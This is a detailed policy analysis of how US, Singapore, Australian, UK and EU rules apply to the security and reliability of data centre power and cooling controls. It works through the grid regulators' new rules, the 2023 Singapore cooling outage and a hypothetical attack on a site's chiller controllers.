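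When a line fault makes the voltage dip for a fraction of a second, each UPS switches its servers to batteries, as designed. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* adds that cooling drives and backup generator controls can also cut demand rapidly. One site doing this makes no difference, but when dozens do it together, power stations produce more electricity than is being used, so frequency and voltage swing. PJM restored the balance in nine minutes, within the 30 that NERC allows, and reported no significant effect on reliability.

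The data centres' tenants may have seen the event as a success because the backup equipment worked, but the chair of PJM's operating committee said the facilities were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early.

NERC warned grid companies about large loads in 2025 and found that most lacked adequate procedures. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind (NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026)). The alert gave grid companies seven "essential actions" for studying and monitoring data centres and similar loads, but it did not bind the data centres themselves. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that grid companies had to answer 33 questions by August but faced no penalty for failing to carry out the actions.

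Mandatory rules are now close. On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to file standards for "computational loads", and criteria for registering them, by the end of 2026 (FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026)). Grid rules had left power companies to plan around electricity demand, and the National Law Review suggests that FERC may be considering direct duties for a class of consumers for the first time. The legal basis is FERC's authority over "all users, owners and operators" of the main grid. A 300-megawatt campus is plausibly a user, although a company resisting registration could argue that Congress left retail customers to the states.

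NERC's first draft, in April, covered sites of 20 megawatts or more connected at 60 kilovolts, with more than 1 megawatt of IT load (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026). In August NERC raised the thresholds to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts and split the registration into an owner and an operator, which suits an industry where one company often owns the building and another runs the plant. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026), and they will not be binding until FERC approves them.

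Some hypothetical sites show how the new thresholds would combine with the existing ones for generators:

| Site | Proposed rules for computational loads | Existing rules for generators |
|---|---|---|
| 40 MW colocation site on a 138 kV line | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| 300 MW campus on a 230 kV line, with diesel backup only | In scope | Out of scope |
| The same campus with 200 MW of gas turbines for its own use | In scope | Probably out of scope |
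| The same campus, selling 150 MW of that power to the grid | In scope | In scope |
| 300 MW campus with its own power plant and no grid connection | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The last row makes sense for a grid regulator, because a site with no grid connection cannot disturb the grid, but it would be strange if the purpose were to protect the data centre.

The August drafts that NERC (2026) listed include three new standards. The first covers interconnection studies and modelling data, the second covers operational data and communications, and the third covers the coordination of protective equipment and the recording of disturbances. NERC (2026) explains in a presentation that owners would have to give grid planners a computer model of each site, with documents showing that the model matches the design and settings of the installed equipment.

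This does affect facility controls, because an owner must find out the settings of its UPS units and relays to document them. In *FERC Moves to Bring Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*, Snell & Wilmer warns clients that backup systems, controls and protection settings may all become relevant to compliance. A reliable record of settings also helps security, because staff can use it to spot unauthorised changes.

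But the three new standards and FERC's order deal with equipment that behaves as its owner configured it. The standards are not about cyber security, and the order doesn't mention it. An attacker who could change the settings of many UPS units at once, perhaps through a manufacturer's remote service, might deliberately cause an event like the one in July. The security of UPS controls is therefore a problem for the grid as well as for tenants, and NERC could reasonably address it in its second phase of standards. FERC requires a workplan for that phase by 1 March 2027 but leaves its content largely open.

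The two kinds of protection can also conflict. After the July event, PJM began considering "ride-through" requirements, under which data centres would have to stay connected to the grid during brief disturbances. Operators would then have less freedom to switch to batteries immediately. Servers can usually tolerate very short dips, so this may do little harm, but operators would have to set their equipment partly to suit the grid, though they installed it to protect their customers.

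### Connection rules and state law

FERC is also changing the terms on which large sites connect to the grid. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to write clearer rules for data centres built next to power plants and to offer three new types of transmission service (Stradford (2026)). In June 2026 it told all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for large loads within 60 days. PJM responded with a plan to study new loads and new generators together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on issues such as flexible demand, customers who bring their own generating capacity, and cost transparency (Howland (2026), *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

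These rules mainly decide how fast a site connects and who pays, but some go further. The Midwestern grid operator MISO has proposed reliability requirements for loads above 50 megawatts. Those with at least 25 megawatts of IT equipment would form a separate class, so that MISO can aim some requirements at data centres (Howland (2026), in *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). None of these measures requires data centres to secure their cooling.

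States have acted mostly through electricity policy. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that special tariffs for large customers are proliferating. Texas has one of the more demanding laws, Senate Bill 6 of 2025, which covers new loads of 75 megawatts or more. Such sites must tell the authorities about their backup generators, and newer ones must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply in a grid emergency. This equipment protects households from blackouts, but it is also another remote control over a data centre's power that must be secured. FERC's connection orders do not apply to the Texas grid, although NERC's reliability standards do.

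Other state laws do little to protect data centers' power and cooling systems. General data security statutes, such as New York's, require reasonable safeguards for personal information, which a chiller controller doesn't hold.

### Should data centres have a sector of their own?

The debate on formal status became more urgent in March 2026, when Iranian drones targeted two Amazon data centres. At the House hearing the following month, some witnesses argued for a standalone data centre sector, according to CyberScoop. All of them agreed with Representative Vince Fong that Congress should copy Britain, which, according to MeriTalk, treats data centres, space and telecommunications as separate sectors.

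Britain is an odd model for this argument because its designation placed data infrastructure under communications and created no duties. Copying it exactly would leave American operators with roughly the same legal duties they have now.

The better argument for formal critical infrastructure status is that no agency currently has to plan for "continuity of compute", meaning AI data centres that keep running through attacks and failures. The American Security Project wants the government to treat this as a matter of national importance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes an AI sector under CISA that would cover frontier models and specialised hardware as well as data centres (SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026)). The group argues that one attack could spread through several industries. Formal status would also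 bring access to federal services, tools and resources, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

If data centers became a separate critical infrastructure sector and CIRCIA's final rule kept the approach of the 2024 proposal, a large colocation company could no longer avoid reporting cyber incidents by claiming to be a landlord.

Others put more weight on voluntary partnership. Samuel Visner chairs the space industry's information sharing centre, which its members lead and mostly pay for. He told the subcommittee that it runs a watch centre and has agreements with several government agencies (Visner (2026)). Montgomery's six recommendations likewise aimed to improve CISA's ability to work with owners and operators. Companies will probably talk more freely to a body they control than to a regulator that can fine them. Visner and Montgomery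 both backed Fong's proposal, so they evidently see formal status as compatible with partnership.

For power and cooling, the more important disagreement is over why a plant room might be insecure. If operators don't know about a threat, a warning from CISA or an industry centre could be enough. If they know but decide that better security isn't worth the money, which was the British government's worry in 2023, only a legal duty is likely to change their minds. Sector status helps operators learn about threats but does almost nothing to make them spend more on security. Even sharing warnings requires a working partnership, and the administration went more than a year without replacing the one it had abolished.

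It is also unclear which agency should lead. Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers CISA, but the Commerce and Treasury departments already have significant roles in AI policy. An AI sector would also exclude a data centre that held hospital records but ran no AI, while a data centre sector would include it. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, former Homeland Security official Dave Wulf said that an attack on a water system or an electrical substation could take a data centre down. Whichever agency led would depend on others for these utilities, since the EPA would still lead on water systems and the Department of Energy on electrical substations.

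## What do laws written specifically for data centres require in Singapore and Australia?

Singapore has gone further than the American proposals for a data centre sector by passing a law on data centres themselves. The Digital Infrastructure Bill, which its Parliament approved on 7 October 2026, will require large data centres to have a licence. Australia covers data centres in a general statute, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which has a class for businesses that store or process data. A site's customers and the data it serves determine whether it falls into that class, regardless of how little electricity it uses.

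### The cooling failure behind Singapore's law

On 14 October 2023, customers of DBS, Singapore's largest bank, and of Citibank lost access to online banking, payments and cash machines. Both banks used the same data centre, managed by Equinix. NTU's *Disruptions to critical services highlight urgent need to dig deep* reports Equinix's explanation that a contractor's error produced an incorrect signal, which closed the valves on the chilled water tanks. The building overheated and the banks' computers shut down.

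Each bank had a backup data centre that it tested every year, but neither could fully recover there. DBS had misconfigured its network, and Citibank had connection problems. The government estimated that 810,000 attempts to reach the banks' digital services failed between 2:54 pm and 4:47 am the next day (Mondo Visione, *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption*, 2023). Customers could not complete about 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions.

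The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates banks, requires them to be able to restore critical systems within four hours. After DBS suffered five disruptions in eight months, the authority punished the bank by barring it from new business ventures and non-essential IT changes for six months. The authority did not oversee Equinix, DBS's data centre supplier, because it leaves banks to supervise their own suppliers. The government said it was studying how to strengthen data centres themselves.

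This outage is better evidence for protecting cooling controls than the London heatwave failure of 2022. According to Equinix, the valves closed because they received the wrong signal, not because the plant was worn out or overwhelmed by the weather. An intruder able to send that signal could presumably have caused the same outage. But this was an accident, and a stronger password does not stop an authorised contractor from making a mistake, though having a second person check the change might have prevented this one.

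The outage also weakens techUK's argument that a well-designed service survives the loss of one building. The heat did not affect the backup sites, but they still failed to take over because of unrelated problems that annual tests had missed.

### Which sites need a Singapore licence

The new law creates two licences, both issued by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media. The security duties come with the "foundational digital infrastructure" licence. A data centre needs this licence if it has a critical IT load of at least 10 megawatts and serves outside customers through colocation or cloud services. A cloud company needs one if it earns an average of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore over three years. Revenue from rented computing infrastructure and software platforms counts towards that threshold, but revenue from finished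 software does not.

About two-thirds of Singapore's roughly 70 data centres are over the thresholds, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). The proportion is high, even though the threshold is ten times the UK Bill's main one, because Singapore's sites are large. The national capacity of more than 1.6 gigawatts averages roughly 23 megawatts per site.

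The other licence covers every data centre of at least 3 megawatts, including those that companies run for themselves, and is mainly about energy efficiency. Operators will have to meet a limit on power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total energy use to the energy its IT equipment uses. Efficiency can conflict with reliability. For example, running the halls warmer saves energy but leaves staff less time to act when the cooling fails.

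Descriptions of Singapore's megawatt test differ in much the same way as they do in Britain. AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026) describes critical IT load as the power that IT equipment uses during operations. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI)'s *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) defines it as the maximum power that the site is designed to supply to that equipment. The ministry has promised to explain, before licensing begins, how it will determine the load.

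### What the licence requires

Holders of the security licence will have to protect their services against physical and cyber threats, keep plans for business continuity and disaster recovery, and report specified incidents to IMDA. These incidents include service disruptions as well as cyber attacks, so licence holders could have to report a repeat of the October 2023 failure even if no attack caused it.

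Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, which Parliament amended in 2024, also imposes cyber duties on the same kinds of business. MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) presents the new law as covering the remaining risks, including technical failures, fires and "power or cooling issues". A cyberattack on a chiller would fall under both laws. Where the reporting requirements are similar, the ministry plans to have operators report only to IMDA, which will pass the information to the Cyber Security Agency.

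IMDA can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore. If the higher figure applies, as is usual with fines of this kind, the percentage sets the maximum once local turnover passes S$10 million. The UK Bill's maximum of 4% of worldwide turnover could mean a larger fine for a global cloud company.

IMDA can also issue binding directions and suspend or revoke a licence. Fines and directions are more credible sanctions than revocation, even though revocation seems the most severe. Revoking the licence of a data centre that houses banks' computers would be hard, because closing the site would cause the disruption that the law is meant to prevent.

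All the MPs who debated the Bill supported it, though some asked whether it would drive investment to neighbouring countries and whether owners of older buildings would get help with upgrades. The Bill sets out a framework and, as in Britain, most of the detail will come later in regulations and codes of practice. Operators will have six months to apply for a licence after the Act takes effect.

### What Singapore has written about cooling controls

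The ministry said it would draw on a set of voluntary guidelines from February 2025 for the codes, so those guidelines are the best indication of what the codes will contain. AsiaOne reported that Tan Kiat How, the minister leading the debate, argued that voluntary measures had raised standards but could not ensure consistent results. *Singapore passes Bill to tighten security, sustainability rules for major data centres* (Zaidi, 2026) also describes a move from voluntary standards to a mandatory baseline.

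IMDA's *Advisory Guidelines for Resilience and Security of Data Centres* (2025) warn of too little spare power during planned maintenance, poor protection against lightning, cooling without enough redundancy, and weak monitoring of power and cooling. They also describe someone compromising the system that manages the data centre's infrastructure and causing "unauthorised temperature changes", which is almost exactly the set-point attack. The EU's detailed rules cover such an attack only by implication.

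Several of the recommended measures would help in a plant room. Operators should divide their networks into separate zones, vet outside contractors and log what happens on their systems. More than one person should approve configuration changes, and someone else should carry them out. When maintenance disables the usual alarms, operators should monitor the systems another way.

As with ENISA's guidance, some of the other advice fits office computers better than power and cooling controllers. The guidelines call for timely security patches and regular vulnerability scans but make no allowance for old controllers.

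MDDI plans separate codes for cloud and colocation sites, and intends the requirements to apply only to what the operator directly controls. In a colocation building, they would cover the central chillers but not the tenants' servers. The limit is less clear in halls with liquid cooling, where a tenant may install its own coolant distribution units. The operator could then be responsible for the water loop but not for the controller that sets the flow to the chips.

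### How a site qualifies in Australia

Australia's Act originally covered electricity, gas, water and ports. Parliament extended it in 2021 to eleven sectors, one of which is data storage or processing. A facility in this sector becomes a "critical data storage or processing asset" if its provider uses it wholly or primarily to serve either of two kinds of customer on a commercial basis:

- a federal, state or territory government, or a public body set up under its laws
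- a company responsible for another critical infrastructure asset, such as a major hospital or power station, if the service involves "business critical data"

Business critical data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people. It also includes information needed to operate the customer's critical asset, and information about the asset's systems, research or risk management.

The provider must also know that it is serving such a customer. This requirement addresses techUK's objection that an operator may not know what its tenants run. A company responsible for a critical asset must take reasonable steps to tell an outside provider that the provider is handling business critical data. On a plain reading, this duty to notify can pass down a chain of suppliers. If a hospital notifies its software supplier, the supplier's own system may become a critical asset, and the supplier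 must then notify the data centre that houses it. If one supplier forgets to do so, the data centre operator may never learn that it has duties.

Amendments passed in November 2024 took effect in stages up to April 2025. They clarified that a critical asset includes its owner's own data storage systems if those hold business critical data and a problem with them could affect the asset. A hospital's computer room can therefore be covered as part of the hospital, even though it sells no service. In discussing pressure on electricity, water and land, Lee mentions that Australia was also working on legislation for data centres in 2026.

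### The Australian risk management programme

The company responsible for a critical data storage asset must adopt a written risk management programme and identify hazards that could seriously affect the asset. It must minimise or eliminate the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The programme covers four groups of hazard: cyber and information security, personnel, supply chain, and physical and natural hazards. The company's board must approve an annual report to the government.

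Under rules issued in 2023, the risks that a programme must address include interference with operational technology (OT) that is essential to the asset's functioning, and remote access to the systems that control or monitor the asset's operations. A chiller controller with a permanent connection to its manufacturer raises both risks, so an operator in Australia would struggle to argue that its cooling plant is merely a utility. The rules also list heatwaves among the natural hazards, so the programme should consider whether the condensers can cope with extreme heat.

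The cyber part is weaker. A company must comply with a recognised framework, but it can choose the Essential Eight, a set of measures that Australia's cyber agency designed mainly for internet-connected office IT, or one of several others. It could meet this requirement with little work in the plant room, although it would still have to address OT risks elsewhere in its programme.

Some of the most sensitive sites are exempt. Providers with the "strategic" level of the government's hosting certification, which it uses to decide who may house its data, do not need a programme for the assets concerned and instead report annually to the government. This avoids checking the same site twice, but protection of the cooling controls then depends on how well the certification covers them.

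Australian operators must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly disrupts essential services, and within 72 hours if its effect is less serious. These deadlines apply to unauthorised acts, not accidents, so an operator would have no duty under these rules to report that a contractor had closed the wrong valves.

### When the Australian government can step in

The Act also lets the government intervene while an incident is under way. The Home Affairs minister can authorise officials to demand information or order a company to take particular action, but only if there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and no other regulatory system could deal with the problem effectively. The government can order action only if the company is also unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself.

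In the most serious cyber incidents, the minister can authorise a request to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, to work directly on the company's systems. The prime minister and defence minister must agree. The agency could, for example, remove malicious software from a building management system that the operator could no longer control.

Technology companies objected to this power when the government proposed it, arguing that outsiders unfamiliar with a system could make an incident worse. The objection is particularly strong for cooling equipment, where restarting the wrong controller can stop the flow of cooling water. The conditions on the power make intervention unlikely, and the government has no grounds to intervene when an operator is coping with the incident.

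Under the 2024 amendments, the powers to demand information and order action now cover incidents of any kind, including floods and fires. The agency can still intervene directly only in cyber incidents.

### What each test catches and misses

The two countries can reach opposite answers about the same building:

| Hypothetical site | Singapore's security licence | Australia's data storage class |
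|---|---|---|
| 20 MW colocation site full of video-game servers | Needed | Not covered |
| 2 MW colocation site used mainly by a state government | Not needed | Covered |
| 9 MW colocation site running payment systems for two major banks | Not needed | Covered, if the operator knows it holds their business critical data |
| 12 MW colocation site with a hundred tenants, one of them a major hospital | Needed | Arguable |
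| 15 MW data centre that a bank runs only for itself | Not needed | Not covered, though it may be part of the bank's own critical asset |

Singapore's test is easier to apply, but like the UK Bill's threshold, it can miss a small but important site, such as the one with the two banks. Those banks would still have to meet their own regulator's rules, as DBS and Citibank had to in 2023.

Australia's test reflects a data centre's importance more closely than a test based on megawatts or, as in the EU, company size. It works less well for a building with many kinds of tenant, because the words "wholly or primarily" can be read in two ways. If they mean that most of the site must serve critical customers, one hospital among a hundred tenants is not enough. If they mean only that the site's main business must be storing or processing data, the hospital could bring the whole building under the law.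 An operator would be wise to assume the wider meaning, since the chillers that cool the hospital's servers usually serve the other 99 tenants too.

The Australian test can also exclude data centres whose failure would harm many ordinary businesses. A fire at a Singapore data centre in September 2024 affected cloud services used by e-commerce and other digital platforms, according to MDDI. A site that served only companies like these might hold personal data on millions of people and still fall outside Australia's data storage class, because none of its customers is a government or runs a critical asset. The Australian minister can privately declare an individual site critical if it meets the Act's conditions, but only after someone in government has identified it.

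## Would the duties cover an attack on the cooling controls, and who would answer for it?

In the EU, and in Britain once the Bill is in force, the data centre's operator would answer for an attack on its cooling controls. In the United States, probably nobody would, except under a contract. A hypothetical case shows why.

A colocation company with 300 staff owns and runs a 60-megawatt data centre. A maintenance firm services the chillers, partly through a remote connection to their controllers. An intruder uses that connection to stop the cooling, and all the halls shut down for three hours. The intruder never reaches the tenants' servers, and no tenant loses data.

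| | UK Bill, once in force | NIS2 | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the operator already have a duty to secure the controllers? | Yes. The site is above 1 MW and its service relies on them | Yes. The company is large enough, and its service relies on them | No general duty, though a government contract might create one |
| Must it report the attack? | Yes | Yes | Not yet. Probably yes once the CIRCIA rule is in force |
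| To whom? | Ofcom and the NCSC, then the affected customers | The national incident response team or regulator and, where appropriate, customers | CISA |
| By when? | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a full report | 24 hours, 72 hours, and a final report a month later | 72 hours |
| What is the maximum penalty? | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Set by each country, but at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No fine for a missed report. CISA can issue a subpoena and refer the company to the Justice Department |

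An operator can be fined for neglecting a duty, but suffering an attack is not in itself a breach. Ofcom would ask whether the operator had an inventory of its controllers, knew that the maintenance firm could connect to them, and had limited what the firm could do once connected. An operator that had done all this should have a good defence. One that had left the connection permanently open would find it harder to defend itself in the EU than in Britain, because the Commission's regulation specifically restricts such connections, while the Bill requires only "appropriate and proportionate" measures.

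The percentages hardly matter for a company of this size. If its turnover is £100 million, 4% is £4 million, so the British maximum is the fixed £17 million, about two months' revenue.

The British column shows duties that colocation companies do not have yet. Louise Horton of the security consultancy NCC Group, quoted in SC Media UK's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, does not expect the new rules to be fully in force until 2028 or 2029.

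A publicly traded American operator might have to tell its investors about the attack. Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require a listed company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but they don't require the company to secure its cooling systems. A three-hour shutdown of a company's only site could well be material.

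### The same attack with one fact changed

Suppose an engineer notices the intruder and restores the cooling before any server overheats. The duty to secure the controllers is the same, and a regulator could still fine an operator that had neglected it. The British and EU operators would probably still have to report the attack, because neither law limits reporting to attacks that cause an outage.

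In the United States, CISA's 2024 proposal would probably require the operator to report this attack because the intruder got in through a compromised supplier. The operator would probably not have to report the same attack if the intruder had used a password stolen from its own engineer. The distinction makes some sense, because a compromised supplier may have connections to many other sites.

In August, Baroness Harding of Winscombe proposed removing the doubt about near misses in Britain, according to the UK Parliament's list of amendments. Operators would have to report every near miss and every "cyber threat" within 72 hours. Her definition of a threat includes any potential event that could harm a company's systems, so a routine security bulletin from a chiller manufacturer might qualify. Ofcom would receive so many reports that it might miss the serious ones. Her proposal for a final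 report a month after the full one, giving the likely root cause, is more useful because an operator may not know within 72 hours how an intruder got in.

If the shutdown was an accident, the British and EU operators would still have to report it, because the service stopped. A technician at the maintenance firm might have sent the wrong command, much as a contractor's error shut down the Singapore data centre in 2023. The American operator would not have to report an accident to CISA, because CIRCIA covers only unauthorised acts. But during the first few hours, nobody may know whether a chiller stopped because of an accident or an attack. The British and EU operators can start writing their reports without knowing the cause, while the American operator has to investigate it to find out whether it must report.

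The security measures that matter also change. As in Singapore, having a second person check the command would have helped more than a stronger password. The Commission's regulation requires procedures for controlling changes to systems, but a British operator would have to work out for itself that "appropriate" measures include them.

### When the tenant runs its own liquid cooling

Now suppose one tenant rents a 20-megawatt hall, cools its servers with its own coolant distribution units, and has its own contractor maintain them. The intruder stops those units. The operator still supplies electricity and chilled water, so its service has arguably not failed, and the operator may have nothing to report.

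Whether the tenant has a duty depends on its business. A cloud company has one under both the NIS Regulations and NIS2. A bank answers to its financial regulators. A company that uses the servers only for itself may have no duty, because a service that a company provides solely for its own business is not cloud computing under the Bill as the UK Parliament published it in November 2025.

Ofcom might still be able to regulate such a tenant. The Bill's definition of a data centre includes part of a building, so a hall whose cooling the tenant manages could itself be an enterprise data centre. At 20 megawatts, it would exceed the 10-megawatt enterprise threshold. The tenant could argue that the landlord provides the structure and that the tenant only brought its own equipment. Clause 4 doesn't settle the point. If that argument succeeded, nobody would have to tell a regulator if 20 megawatts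 of servers went down for three hours.

The equipment is often not fully separate either. A tenant's cooling units may exchange temperature and flow readings with the landlord's building management system. British law can treat connected devices as a single system, so the landlord and tenant could both have a duty to secure the connection. They should agree in the lease who does what, since each may otherwise assume the other is doing the work.

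### When someone else owns the power plant

On-site power plants are likely to become more common in Britain. Under the UK Government's voluntary Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, "exceptionally strategic" data centres can use on-site generation, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. Specialist companies often build and own these plants.

Ownership of the power plant by a separate company matters if an intruder reaches the turbine controls and the site loses power for three hours, but not if the attack is on the chillers. The data centre operator would still have to report the outage in Britain and the EU, but it may have no access to the turbine controls. In that case, it could protect them only through its contract with the plant's owner.

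The plant's owner may have no duty of its own. In Great Britain, the NIS Regulations automatically cover electricity generators only above 2 gigawatts, more than thirty times the size of this plant. NIS2 lists electricity producers, but a company set up to own one plant may have a dozen staff and fall below the size test unless it belongs to a larger group. In the United States, a plant of this size that mainly serves the site would probably be exempt from NERC's standards for generators.

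### How responsibility divides

The operator can hire a maintenance firm to secure the controllers, but it cannot transfer its legal duty to that firm. If the firm is careless, Ofcom can still fine the operator, which must then try to recover its losses under the contract. The operator may not be able to recover the fine itself. In 2010 the Court of Appeal stopped Safeway, a supermarket chain, from suing former directors and employees to recover a competition fine. It is uncertain whether the courts would apply the same reasoning to a claim against a contractor.

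A landlord that only owns the building and leases it to a colocation company that runs the plant would probably have no duties, since it does not provide the data centre service. The colocation company's own tenants have little control over the chillers. Their protection is mostly in their contracts, which typically cap the operator's liability and give tenants a discount on the rent after an outage, though the discount may be far smaller than their losses. An operator might also try to call the attack force majeure, but that would be hard to argue when the intruder came through a connection the operator had allowed.

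The maintenance firm may have duties as a managed service provider, which both the Bill and NIS2 regulate. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that these providers "have deep access into their customers' systems", which makes them attractive to attackers. She was thinking of companies that provide remote IT support, but the description also fits a firm that can log in to the chillers at forty data centres.

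The Bill's definition fits less well. It defines a managed service as the "ongoing management of information technology systems" through access to the customer's network and information systems. A pump controller is clearly a network and information system, but because the Bill uses both phrases, a refrigeration firm could argue that "information technology systems" means something narrower, such as servers and office computers, and that it manages chillers instead. A firm contracted to run the building management software would have a weaker argument. NIS2's definition avoids the problem because it includes the maintenance of "any other network and information systems".

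Both laws normally exclude small firms, using the same EU size test that NIS2 applies to data centre providers. A firm above that size would have to secure the systems it uses to provide its service, such as the computers from which its technicians connect. The operator would remain responsible for its own end of the connection.

In Britain, a managed service provider would report to the Information Commission, so Ofcom and the Commission could each receive a report of the same attack. In August the government proposed that these firms should consider the compromise of any data relating to their service, not only data about its users, when they decide whether an incident is reportable. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) describes this as broadening the types of data compromise that companies must consider. Under the proposal, a maintenance firm would more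 clearly have to consider the theft of connection details for a customer's chillers.

NIS2 also makes the operator responsible for choosing its suppliers well. Article 21 requires it to consider each direct supplier's weaknesses, product quality and security practices, including how the supplier develops software. The Commission's regulation also requires the operator to keep a register of its direct suppliers and consider whether it could switch to another. Switching is hard where only the manufacturer can service a chiller. The duty covers only direct suppliers, so if the maintenance firm uses a subcontractor, the operator has to rely on its contract with the firm.

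### Designating a critical supplier in Britain

The Bill would let Ofcom regulate an individual supplier of a data centre by designating it as a "critical supplier". Clause 12 sets four conditions:

- the company supplies goods or services directly to an operator that Ofcom regulates
- it relies on network and information systems to do so
- an incident affecting those systems could disrupt essential services, and the disruption would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in some part of the UK
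- it is not already regulated for the same service, for example as a managed service provider

Ofcom must also consider whether the operator could get the same goods or services elsewhere, and whether the operator's own duties, or another regulator, could deal with the risk adequately. Before it decides, it must consult the other relevant regulators, give the supplier its reasons and hear the supplier's response. Small and foreign companies can be critical suppliers too.

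The maintenance firm easily meets the first two conditions. If it services only this site, it probably fails the third, unless the tenants include something like a payment system or an ambulance service. If it can connect to forty data centres, it probably passes, because Ofcom can take into account the disruption to all the firm's regulated customers. Ofcom might still decide that each operator could manage the risk by restricting the connection. That would be reasonable if the firm served one site, but a bad decision if it served forty, because no operator would know how many others depend on the firm.

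Designation alone would not require the firm to secure its systems, because Clause 12 contains no security duty for critical suppliers. Their duties would presumably come from regulations that ministers make under Part 3 of the Bill.

Peers proposed both narrowing and widening regulators' power to designate suppliers. Lord Ravensdale wanted to stop regulators from designating a company solely because it supplies one operator. This would keep the power for suppliers whose failure could spread widely, but it would also exclude the power plant company, whose only customer might be a very important data centre. Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones wanted to include companies that supply an operator through intermediaries, according to the UK Parliament's *Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*. Their amendment suits plant rooms better, because neither the people with the passwords nor the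 manufacturer need be a direct supplier. A subcontractor serviced the air conditioning at Guy's and St Thomas', and a building contractor may well buy the chillers for a data centre.

### The August 2026 proposals on risky vendors

The British government also wants to be able to stop operators from using particular suppliers. In June 2026 Parliament was considering a clause that would only have required ministers to review the risks from suppliers linked to foreign states. In August the government went much further and proposed "vendor-related directions". *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the government called vendors with connections to hostile states a "growing and serious" threat.

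A minister could give a direction if an operator's use of another company's goods, services or facilities could create a risk to national security, and if the direction was necessary and proportionate. The direction could forbid the operator to install a make of controller, restrict its use, or require its removal. It would have to name the vendor and the product and allow a reasonable time for any required action. The minister would normally have to consult the operator and the vendor first and publish a notice afterwards, but could skip either step for reasons of national security.

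The test's wording does not mention hostile states, so a minister could act against a maintenance firm from a friendly country if the firm's poor security put enough important sites at risk. Ministers could also make regulations extending the power to companies that supply essential goods or services to operators, including companies that no regulator has designated. A minister could then give the maintenance firm a direction about the software it uses to connect.

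A separate amendment would let ministers require companies to refer certain purchases to the government before making them. A data centre developer may order dozens of chillers at once, so a slow decision could delay the whole site. The government proposed a power to set time limits for these decisions but did not propose specific limits.

Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Media UK that the proposals leave "high-risk supplier" undefined, so security managers can't prepare for a ban. She also saw a tension between ministers choosing suppliers and businesses remaining responsible for supply chain risk. Preparation is especially important for cooling equipment because a chiller controller may be part of a machine that its owner expected to use for 15 years, while a laptop can be replaced fairly quickly. Removing banned equipment can take years. When the British government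 announced a ban on Huawei equipment in 5G networks in 2020, it gave phone companies until the end of 2027 to comply.

A published list of risky vendors would help buyers, but it would also cause diplomatic trouble and could quickly go out of date. In the meantime, an operator can reduce its risk by buying equipment whose controller can be replaced without replacing the whole machine.

### What the EU requires of the maker

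Unlike the duties described so far, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, applies directly to manufacturers. It covers hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, which includes almost any modern cooling controller. It also covers an online service that the manufacturer provides for the controller, such as a remote monitoring portal, if the controller needs that service to perform one of its functions.

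The Act applies in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that test products |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents affecting their products |
| 11 December 2027 | All the other duties, including secure design and security updates |

A maker therefore already has to report if an intruder exploits a flaw in its controller. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours, both to a national incident response team and to ENISA. It must also inform affected users, which in the invented case could warn other data centres with the same chillers. If the intruder simply used the maintenance firm's password, the controller may have no flaw, and the maker may have nothing to report.

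From December 2027, makers must not sell a controller with known exploitable weaknesses. The controller must have secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and a way to record security events. The maker must also fix weaknesses for a support period that reflects how long customers are likely to use the product. This is normally at least five years, but a controller that buyers expect to run for 15 years should be supported for longer. A maker that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities can order it to withdraw or recall the product.

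Most cooling controllers will probably fall into the Act's ordinary category, in which makers can check their own products. This keeps costs down, but an operator should not treat the maker's declaration as the result of an independent test.

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's Act for industrial equipment. Its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 covers consumer products such as smart televisions. British operators may benefit from the EU's rules if manufacturers sell the same controller everywhere, but they would have to secure any right to updates by contract. The United States has no such general federal law either. A California law that took effect in 2020 requires "reasonable" security features in connected devices sold there, but it is much less demanding than the EU's Act.

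### What the laws still miss

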